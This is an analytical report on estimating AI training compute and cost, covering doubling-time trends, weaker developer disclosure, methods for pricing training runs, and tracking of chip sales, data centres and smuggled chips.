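Amodei and Hernandez found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They sampled 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, and aimed to estimate that compute within a factor of two or three. Compute increased 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. OpenAI later added order-of-magnitude estimates for systems from 1959 to 2012 and found that compute had doubled about every two years in that period.

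Three years later, Alex Lyzhov argued in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. By Lyzhov's estimates, the compute of the largest runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend would have required a run with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Lyzhov estimated that such a run would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

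In *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser instead described the 3.4-month doubling as continuing more or less without interruption, although they also warned that a slowdown might have begun. The endpoints fit Lyzhov's account better, since GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out 31 months earlier. Compute doubled every 3.4 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, but every 4.9 months between AlexNet and GPT-3.

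*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) assembled a much larger dataset of 123 milestone systems, which later grew into Epoch AI's model database. It divided the history into three eras. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, roughly in line with progress in chips. In the deep learning era that followed, it doubled every 5.7 months. A separate group of large-scale models appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, and used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the earlier trend predicted. Compute for this group doubled only every 9.9 months (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 17.1).

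When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at September 2012 to December 2017, their 31 models gave a doubling time of 3.7 months for training compute. This is close to OpenAI's 3.4, so the larger sample doesn't explain why their overall result differs from OpenAI's. The 62 models after that period gave 4.5 months, but a single line fitted through both periods gave 5.7 months, a longer doubling time than in either period alone.

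This can happen because the two lines don't meet. The earlier line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, while the later one starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹. The huge AlphaGo systems probably pull up the end of the earlier line, and a larger number of modest models pull down the start of the later one. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on which systems are in the dataset and where the researcher divides the timeline.

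Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI's trend mixed two groups of models. The trend started with ordinary models and ended with large-scale ones, so the jump between the groups looked like fast growth. Lyzhov's comparison then started from the top of that jump. This explanation is plausible, but the boundary between the groups is partly subjective. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match. They tried other thresholds and got similar doubling times (10.3 to 11.6 months), but said they weren't confident in the distinction.

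Sevilla and colleagues also allowed for errors in the data. Their comparisons of estimation methods had found differences of up to a factor of two, so they multiplied each estimate by a random number between one half and two and refitted the trend a thousand times. This accounts for independent errors but not for errors shared across estimates. It also can't correct for models missing from the data, and they listed undisclosed large models among the possible reasons for the slower growth among the largest models.

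Epoch AI's latest figures estimate that the training compute of language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That scope excludes AlphaGo Zero and most of the stall that Lyzhov described.

Later models provide a rough test of these rates. The trend for record-setting models in Sevilla and colleagues' data had reached about 10²⁴ FLOP by February 2022. The table continues to July 2025, 41 months later, when xAI released Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP).

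| Source of the rate | Systems | Doubling time | Projected record, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Lyzhov | Largest runs, 2018–2021 | Over 36 months | Under 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Sevilla and colleagues, deep learning trend | 72 ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale trend | 16 models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
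| Epoch AI | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

OpenAI's rate gives a figure about nine times too high, and the large-scale trend gives one 28 times too low. Lyzhov described 2018 to 2021 well, but extending the stall would have given a figure wrong by a factor of more than 200. The trend for ordinary models comes within a factor of four, even though it leaves out the systems that set records. Epoch AI's rate comes closest, as expected, because Epoch AI fitted it partly to models from the same years. In this test, twelve years of data on ordinary models were a better guide to the frontier than a few years of data on record-breaking models, though one test can't establish a general rule.

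### What developers have stopped disclosing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies since 2023 on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was about 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

Part of this fall comes from changes to the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the rest became stricter. Four companies were also new, and two of them tied for the lowest score. Cooperation declined too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the index, shows that 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

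Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but no figure in 2025, even though it had one of the highest scores in the index.

Compute is one of the topics on which companies disclose least. Nine indicators cover it, including the FLOP of the final training run, the total with experiments, the chips and the length of training. In the wider group of 34 indicators about the resources behind a model, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three points, and Mistral and Midjourney scored none. The only indicator in the group that a large majority satisfied was the name of the compute provider, which nine of the 13 companies disclosed. The name might help an outsider guess the type of chip, but not how many chips the developer used or for how long.

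Developers that release their models for download don't reliably publish compute figures either. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the index's indicators to 41 such releases from 17 model families. Only two releases met the criterion for the final training run's compute, and only two met the one for training time. Between successive releases in the same family, they counted six gains and ten losses on compute indicators. OLMo 3, from a family known for its openness, gained credit for disclosing its hardware but lost the credit OLMo 2 had for disclosing training compute.

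Outsiders may still be able to estimate the compute for a release that fails the criterion. Some of the reports give chip-hours or a compute budget, but not enough detail to meet it. More importantly, 37 of the 41 releases met the criterion for dataset size, and anyone can count the parameters of a model they have downloaded. Dataset size and parameter count are usually enough for the counting method.

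Other reviews found a similar pattern. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models, which averaged 97% for architecture but only 11.5% for compute and energy. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), Meta publishes chip-hours and chip types for its Llama releases alongside their carbon emissions. Chip-hours and chip types are the main inputs for the hardware method. For downloadable models, then, poor disclosure mostly means extra work for outsiders, whose estimates can often still reach the Confident class.

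### Closed models of 2025 and 2026

Outsiders have much less information about closed models, which developers offer only through their own products and services. OpenAI published a long research paper on GPT-3 but withheld even the architecture of GPT-4. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how OpenAI's documentation for the GPT-5 models is scattered across system cards, launch posts and product pages. In the 2025 index, OpenAI, Google and xAI scored zero for model information, which includes size and architecture. Outsiders can't use the counting method without a parameter count.

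When developers disclose little about a model's training, outsiders have to estimate its compute from benchmark scores, leaks and whatever the developer mentions about its hardware. According to Epoch AI, some developers say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. Epoch AI still publishes estimates for some closed models and marks those it rates Speculative with a question mark on its charts. Models without an estimate don't appear on the compute chart.

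These gaps can look like a slowdown. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed the year-old Grok 4 as the largest known training run. At fivefold yearly growth, the record would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. The chart can't show whether no developer had trained a model that large or one had and outsiders lacked the information to estimate it.

Newer training methods make compute even harder to estimate. After pretraining, the initial training on text, developers now often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training program reinforces successful attempts. Generating an attempt takes two FLOP per parameter for each token because it uses only forward passes, while learning from it takes the usual six. To estimate the total, an outsider would need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many of them it learned from.

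Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and is pretrained on 10 trillion tokens of text. The formula gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model then generates another 10 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning and is trained on a quarter of them, generation takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training takes 1.5 × 10²⁴. This stage adds 58% to the compute, and an estimate based on the pretraining data would miss all of it. The hardware method would include it if the developer reported the full training time, but the usual assumption of 30 to 50% utilization may be too high for generating text.

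Epoch AI records fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, separately from the main training compute. It classifies training as fine-tuning mainly when the developer describes it that way or when a separate phase clearly starts from a finished model. Two developers could do the same amount of reinforcement learning but have different figures for main training compute because they described it differently.

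Training compute excludes inference, the running of a finished model to answer users. In 2018, OpenAI thought that inference already took up most of the computing done with neural networks. Many recent models score higher when they generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. With the same training compute, the 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens and at least 100 times that for one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning.

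If a model scores higher because it reasons for longer, the benchmark method overestimates its training compute. Comparing the model only with others that reason for a similar length of time would help, but few of those have known training compute. A forecaster who tracks only training compute will also miss this source of better performance.

For some closed developers, the total number of chips limits how much compute a training run could have used. Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity the leading companies use, in H100-equivalents. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% utilization could perform at most about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so a claimed training run above that figure would have needed more time or more chips. The limit doesn't show how the company divided its capacity between pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving its users.

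## Estimates of what training runs cost

Few developers publish what a training run cost, so outsiders estimate the chip-hours it took and multiply them by a price per chip-hour. Cottier and colleagues published the most thorough estimates of this kind in a 2024 paper. From 796 notable models in Epoch AI's database, they selected 41 frontier models released between October 2015 and December 2023. To price the hardware, they collected 52 purchase prices and 90 cloud rental prices, covering 24 kinds of chip.

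### Three ways to price a run

The approach that Cottier and colleagues prefer adds up amortized hardware and energy. It begins with the price of the whole cluster:

*acquisition cost = chip price × server factor × network factor × number of chips*

The server factor covers the other parts of a server and the manufacturer's markup. Complete Nvidia servers cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as the eight GPUs inside them. The network factor is 1.23, because connecting the servers accounts for about 19% of a cluster's cost. With these factors, a $15,000 A100 costs about $30,600 once installed.

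After the run, the developer still owns the hardware, but it is worth less because newer chips offer more for the money. Cottier and colleagues assume that its value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves 72% after one year. They charge the run only for the value lost during training:

*value at start = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)*

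*amortized hardware cost ≈ value at start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32*

In the formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the same depreciation rate in natural logarithms (0.14 × ln 10). The formula is a linear approximation, so for a year-long run it gives a cost of 32% of the hardware's value instead of the exact 28%, but most runs are much shorter. Outsiders can often work out chip-hours from training compute without knowing the number of chips or the length of the run.

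Electricity is a separate item:

*energy cost = price per kWh × chip's rated power × share of that power drawn × data-centre overhead × chip-hours*

The rated power includes the chip's share of the server's power. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power on average and that Google's TPUs draw 43%. Cooling and power distribution add 10% at the largest data-centre operators and 25% elsewhere.

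Suppose a developer has 26,000 A100s, starts training 21 months after the chip became available, and trains for 90 days. The cluster cost about $800 million. Each installed chip is worth about $17,400 when training starts and loses about $1,400 of that during the run, so the whole cluster loses $36 million in value. Energy averages 9% of the amortized cost of training frontier models, which would bring the total to about $40 million.

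The cloud-price approach replaces all of this with one multiplication:

*cloud-price cost = rental price per chip-hour × chip-hours*

Cottier and colleagues used the prices of the cloud company each developer most likely rented from, such as Microsoft for OpenAI. When they asked cloud companies for quotes, they found that the real price can be well below the public one. So they used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment, even for developers that may have rented for less time.

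The third approach covers the whole development of a model:

*development cost = compute cost of the final run × multiplier for experiments + staff pay*

*staff pay = contributors × share of working time × yearly pay × years of development*

Cottier and colleagues applied this to GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. The multiplier had a median of 2.2. For staff, they counted the contributors named in each paper. Except for Gemini Ultra, they assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the model, with a range of 5 to 80%. Median yearly pay, including company shares, was $330,000.

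Staff made up 29 to 49% of development cost, hardware 47 to 64% and energy 2 to 6%. Excluding equity, the staff portion falls to 19 to 33%. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff portion, partly because its paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4 and 25 for GPT-3. The staff estimates therefore depend on how broadly a company credits contributors.

### GPT-4 under each definition

| Definition | What it includes | GPT-4 |
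|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | Hardware value lost in the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Cloud-price cost | Chip-hours of the final run at public rental prices | $79 million |
| Development, hardware only | Hardware value lost in the final run and experiments | $90 million |
| Development, total | The same, plus energy and staff | $140–190 million |
| Acquisition cost | Full purchase price of the training cluster | $800 million |

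The cloud-price figure comes from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) that first published Cottier and colleagues' cloud-price estimates. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* reproduces the inflation-adjusted figure from the 2025 edition. Dividing the $90 million hardware cost by hardware's 47 to 64% share of the total gives the total development cost.

All five figures can be correct because they measure different things. Buying a cluster like GPT-4's costs $800 million up front. The final training run used up only about a twentieth of that, and the owner can use the cluster for other work afterwards. A company that rents the same chips for the same time pays about twice the amortized cost, because the cloud provider adds a profit margin and charges for upkeep.

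The choice of method can change which model looks most expensive. By amortized cost, GPT-4 comes first at $40 million and Gemini Ultra second at $30 million. In the AI Index, Gemini Ultra comes first at $192 million, compared with $79 million for GPT-4. Google trained Gemini on its own TPUs, which Cottier and colleagues value at an estimated production cost of about $5,000 each. The AI Index figures use cloud rental prices, as Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training* explains, and Google doesn't pay those prices for its own chips. The lower figure is probably closer to what Google actually spent, and the higher one to what an outsider would have had to pay.

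Cloud-price figures also depend on the rental price chosen. The AI Index puts Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million. Meta's reported compute and chip speed imply about 26 million H100-hours, so that estimate works out at more than $6 an hour. For 2024, Epoch AI uses $1.50 to $3 an hour and describes $2 as the general industry trend. At $2, the same run would have cost $53 million. Comparing an AI Index figure with a newer estimate at $2 an hour would therefore greatly understate how fast costs grew.

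Drawing on the 2025 edition, Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google spent on average 28 times as much on their newest flagship model as on its predecessor. The average covers only three companies, and Meta's 57-fold increase, from $3 million to $170 million, raises it. The time between releases also differs, so forecasters can't use the average as a growth rate.

The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no section on training costs, but it notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training duration for several of their largest models.

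### Weak inputs and how much they matter

Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for the amortized cost of an individual model trained on GPUs. For GPT-4, which they estimate at $40 million, that is $12 million to $160 million. Their estimates of acquisition cost are more certain, within a factor of two for GPUs, because they don't depend on how long the run took.

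The price of TPUs is the weakest input, because Google has never sold the ones in this data. Cottier and colleagues took the geometric mean of a low estimate, based on the manufacturing cost of an H100, and a high estimate, based on the price of comparable GPUs. For a TPU v4, these were about $2,200 and $12,100. The uncertainty affects the growth trend as well as the estimates for single models. With models trained on TPUs included, amortized cost grew 2.4-fold a year, compared with 3.0-fold for the 22 frontier models trained on other chips. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, cost would reach about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027 at the first rate and about $2.6 billion at the second.

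Other assumptions affect the estimates much less. Cottier and colleagues varied the depreciation rate between 0.10 and 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, which changed costs by at most 15% and hardly affected the growth rate. An extreme rate of 0.3 raised costs by 30%. Faster depreciation makes the hardware worth less when training starts but uses up more of its value during the run, and these effects partly cancel out. Shifting the dates of purchase and training changed costs by 10% or less. The growth rate also stayed similar when Cottier and colleagues used the top three, five or 20 models instead of the top ten.

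These tests change one assumption at a time within the same method, but two models allow a comparison with costs that their developers reported. Training OPT-175B took 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, for a total of $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million was 25% too low, and the amortized estimate of $700,000 was 65% too low. For BLOOM, a language model from an international research project, the developers reported a cost of about $3 million, including experiments. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests it cost about $1.2 million. That falls between the amortized estimate of $0.8 million and the cloud-price estimate of $2 million.

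The preferred method gave too low an estimate in both cases. But both models are small by current standards, and a company that owns a huge cluster probably pays less per chip-hour than either project did. No comparable check exists for a model like GPT-4.

Amortized costs also leave out the data centre's buildings and maintenance staff. *The finances of AI* reports Epoch AI's later estimate that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Some of the other 40% is networking and electricity, which the amortized method already includes, so the omitted costs are less than 40% of the total.

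The multiplier for experiments has the least evidence behind it. Training smaller versions of GPT-3 added at least 14% to the compute used for its main run. OPT's developers estimated their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and smaller models accounted for about 63% of BLOOM's compute. Cottier and colleagues based their range of 1.2 to 4 on cases like these.

Newer data suggest a much higher ratio. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of their final training runs. Final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they went public. These percentages imply that total R&D compute spending was about 10, 4 and 8 times the cost of the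 final runs, respectively.

The two sets of numbers measure slightly different things. A company's research spending includes work on models it never releases and on ideas for later ones. Denain and Wu also compare dollars, while the older multiplier compares compute. The two can differ because experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does. As Epoch AI points out in an analysis of AI companies' profits, research for GPT-5 probably also informs its successors, so assigning all of it to GPT-5 would be an accounting choice. A multiplier of 2.2 may be reasonable for the experiments that lead directly to one model, but forecasters estimating what it takes to stay at the frontier should expect a ratio closer to ten.

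### How fast costs have grown

Ben Cottier had already estimated cost trends in Epoch AI's 2023 report, using a simpler method. He divided each system's training compute by the FLOP that a dollar bought at the time, so his estimates cover only the chips. For all 124 systems, he took the FLOP per dollar from the general GPU trend. For 48 of them, he also made a second estimate from the prices of the Nvidia chips that the developers had used. His overall growth rate for costs, 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, is a weighted mixture of the two results.

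| Estimate | Systems | Yearly growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 report, all systems | 124, from 2009 to 2022 | 3.1× | 2.3–3.6× |
| 2023 report, large-scale systems | 25, from 2015 to 2022 | 1.6× | 1.3–2.5× |
| 2024 paper, amortized cost | 41, from 2015 to 2023 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
| 2024 paper, amortized, without TPUs | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× |
| 2024 paper, cloud-price cost | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |
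| 2024 paper, acquisition cost | 40 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× |

The growth rates in the 2024 paper agree well, but partly because the estimates cover the same models and use many of the same chip-hours. Costs based on cloud prices are therefore good enough for estimating growth, even where they are inaccurate for what one developer paid.

The two rates in the 2023 report differ mainly because they cover different systems. The trend for all systems, which tracks the typical notable system, rises from about two cents in 2009 to about $80,000 in 2022. The large-scale trend is flatter because the costs of later systems look modest next to those of the early AlphaGo systems. Cottier acknowledged that the lower rate couldn't last long, because typical systems would soon cost more than large ones if both trends continued.

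Selecting systems far above the general compute trend probably also flattened the large-scale trend. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues tested several ways of choosing frontier models. Only selection by distance from the trend gave clearly slower growth, because it left out many of the earlier and cheaper models. Their top-ten rule avoids this problem. Their newer sample also runs to the end of 2023, so it includes GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

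Extending the large-scale trend would have given a poor forecast. The trend predicted that a large system would cost $80 million to train by the start of 2030, with an interval from $6 million to $700 million, but GPT-4.5 probably passed $80 million in 2025. Cottier's own best guess for the most expensive run of that year, $380 million, was much better.

### Testing the billion-dollar projection

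In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the amortized cost of training the most expensive publicly announced model would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027. GPT-4's $40 million would have to grow 25-fold to reach that level, which would take until November 2026 at 2.4-fold a year. The interval for the growth rate alone gives dates from March 2026 to November 2027.

Fortune (2024) published an Epoch AI projection that the hardware cost of the most expensive models would reach $140 billion by 2030. The amortized trend gives only about $15 billion for the start of 2030, so the $140 billion figure probably refers to buying the hardware. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI called the projection "a naive extrapolation based on historical data".

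GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is the first good test. Epoch AI assumes a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, with each range running from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The geometric midpoints are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million at cloud rental prices. If the three errors are independent, the same percentile range for the cost is roughly $200 million to $750 million.

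Comparing GPT-4.5 with the projection requires an amortized cost, though. With a chip price of $30,000 and a start 17 months after the H100 became available, the amortization formula gives about $1.40 per chip-hour, or $260 million before electricity. The trend from GPT-4 predicts about $230 million for early 2025. GPT-4.5 was on trend, given the uncertainty about the cluster and the length of the run.

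The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. Its amortized cost is about $400 million, roughly ten times GPT-4's, while the trend predicts about $740 million for that month. Reaching $1 billion by January 2027 would require a 2.5-fold increase in half a year.

However, the shortfall may only reflect missing estimates. Grok 4 was still the largest known run by compute in mid-2026. If it also holds the cost record, its $400 million cost was above the $300 million that the trend gives for its release date in July 2025.

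Developers can also choose not to make the final run larger. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If final runs again took 9.6% of the 2025 spending, they would have cost about $860 million in total at cloud prices. OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to have spent $1 billion on a single run in 2025.

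Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Epoch AI's cost estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, comes near that figure only if all three of its inputs are near the top of their ranges. Amodei may have had another model or a broader definition of cost in mind.

By 2026, lack of money was no longer the obstacle to a billion-dollar training run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, though this covers all uses, not just training. A billion-dollar run before 2027 is quite possible, but no public cost estimate for a single model confirms one. The published record is about a factor of two behind the trend, well within the error of any single cost estimate.

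### The cost of a fixed result

The most expensive training run costs more each year because developers keep training larger models, but the cost of reaching any given level of performance has fallen. DAWNBench, a public contest run by the Stanford DAWN research project, measured the cost of reaching a set accuracy directly, ranking entrants by training time and by the price of the cloud machines they used.

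One DAWNBench task was to train a model to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with the right label among its top five guesses 93% of the time. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* reports that the organisers' own first entry took more than ten days and cost $1,112.64. The cheapest entry in the final ranking, published in Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, came from Alibaba Cloud in March 2020 and cost $7.43. The cost fell 150-fold in about two and a half years.

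The cost fell very unevenly. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018) describes how a team from fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, had cut it to about $25 by April 2018. Google reached $12.60 that September. The first year brought an 88-fold reduction and the next 18 months less than a twofold one, so a forecast that extended the average rate would have been badly wrong. The organisers' first entry used standard software without much tuning, so much of the early fall came from removing waste.

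Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) examined the best entry in a smaller image task by removing its improvements one at a time. The result depended on chips with 16-bit circuits, software that could use them, and better training settings, such as processing more images at once, so a price-performance series for chips would capture only part of the gain.

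The cost of reaching a fixed result can vary with the number of machines used. Alibaba's $7.43 entry used one machine. With 16 machines, the same team finished in two minutes and 38 seconds but paid $14.42. The definition of cost was again a problem, because the official ranking didn't use the amount the fast.ai team had actually paid.

The contest stopped taking entries in March 2020, so it doesn't cover large language models. The price of using them has since fallen similarly. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that the price of using a model with GPT-3.5's score on a widely used knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. This price is for running a finished model and depends on companies' profit margins, so it can't replace a data series on training costs. The falling cost of reaching a fixed level of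 performance matters more than the rising cost of the largest run when forecasting who will be able to train a model of today's quality in five years.

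## Chip sales, data centres, company accounts and legal reports

Outsiders can also track computing power without relying on developers' papers. Chip makers report revenue, builders apply for permits, listed companies publish accounts, and a few laws require developers to report on large models. Most of these records show how much capacity exists and who controls it. They can give an upper limit on the compute a training run could have used, but they almost never give the compute or cost of a single model.

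### Chip sales

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold each quarter, starting in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others. Few designers publish unit sales, so Epoch AI often works backwards from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a calculation that amounts to:

*chips sold = computing revenue × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ average price*

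For the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, Nvidia reported $38.9 billion of computing revenue from data centres. Roughly 80% of it, or about $31 billion, came from the Hopper generation, mainly the H100. At an estimated average price of $30,700, that is about a million chips. The split between generations comes mostly from Nvidia's comments to investors, and the price comes from press reports and analysts.

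Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, using each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to the H100's. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper figures agree partly because Epoch AI adjusted its inputs. Its *Changelog* (2026) describes a bug that had made the model's prices too high. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell is therefore a better indication of the model's accuracy.

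Estimates for other designers are based on weaker evidence. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimates their price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. In January 2026, Epoch AI decided that Google had switched to newer TPUs sooner than previously assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their combined computing power by 36%.

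Epoch AI made a larger correction to its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. In January 2026, it was "relatively confident" that Amazon had shipped more than two million in 2024 and 2025. Two months later, after taking account of a figure from Amazon, it cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The reduction is equivalent to about 740,000 H100s, since each Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100. The old estimate was 1.8 times the new one, while most of the database's 90% intervals extend only about 1.5-fold in either direction.

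At launch, the database's total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to 8 January 2026, but the total probably covers sales only up to autumn 2025. Epoch AI later put cumulative sales at about 16 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2025 and 20 million by the end of that year.

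Chips also take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025; if it takes two, about 12 million were. A forecaster who counts all 20 million as running could therefore overstate working capacity by two-thirds.

Epoch AI last updated the sales data on its *AI chips* page on 24 November 2026. It finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The January edition gave 3.3-fold yearly growth in total capacity since 2022, but that average includes the 2023 surge and is too high for a forecast that starts now. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, the total of 16 million in late 2025 would have reached about 42 million a year later.

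These totals count only arithmetic speed, but memory matters more for some work. Epoch AI has a second index for agentic inference, in which a trained model carries out long tasks with a lot of text in memory. On this index, capacity grew 4.6-fold in the same year, and one GB300 is worth eight H200s (the H200 is the H100's successor and has more memory). But in a test on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

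### Supercomputers and data centres

Sales figures show how many chips exist but not how many are connected to each other, as a training run requires. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. The largest had more than 100,000 chips and used as much power as a medium-sized city.

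Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Its total can therefore grow when researchers find existing systems, even if no one builds new ones. A machine that costs billions of dollars is hard to hide, so the trend among the leading systems is more reliable.

Pilz and colleagues found about 75% of the recorded performance in the United States and 15% in China. Chinese owners publish little about their systems. Federal Reserve staff (2026), comparing the two countries, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned systems. But a lower bound on China's capacity isn't a lower bound on its share, because the dataset also misses most American capacity. Epoch AI's newer import data, which combine customs records with domestic production, give the United States 72% of the computing power added since 2022 and China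 about 10%. The two methods have different gaps, so their rough agreement makes the estimates somewhat more credible.

Epoch AI also tracks the largest data centres individually, using satellite images and permits. Permits can show the planned power supply and the number of backup generators. Satellite images show when a building is finished and how much cooling equipment it has, and the cooling limits how much power the chips inside can use. Researchers can then estimate the number of chips from the site's power. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 71,000 H100s. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so if researchers guess the wrong chip generation, their estimate of computing power will be wrong even when their electricity figure is right.

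According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Google's Papillion data centre held it with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2025, an Amazon site in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses had reached 300,000. Images can be most helpful for sites whose owners disclose little. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

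### Chips smuggled to China

US export controls have pushed part of the chip trade out of official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. This figure combines an estimate of chips leaving legal supply chains with an estimate of chips on sale in China.

The first estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for almost 90% of them. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted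 only about 86,000 at its sites, and the missing 50,000 may or may not be in China.

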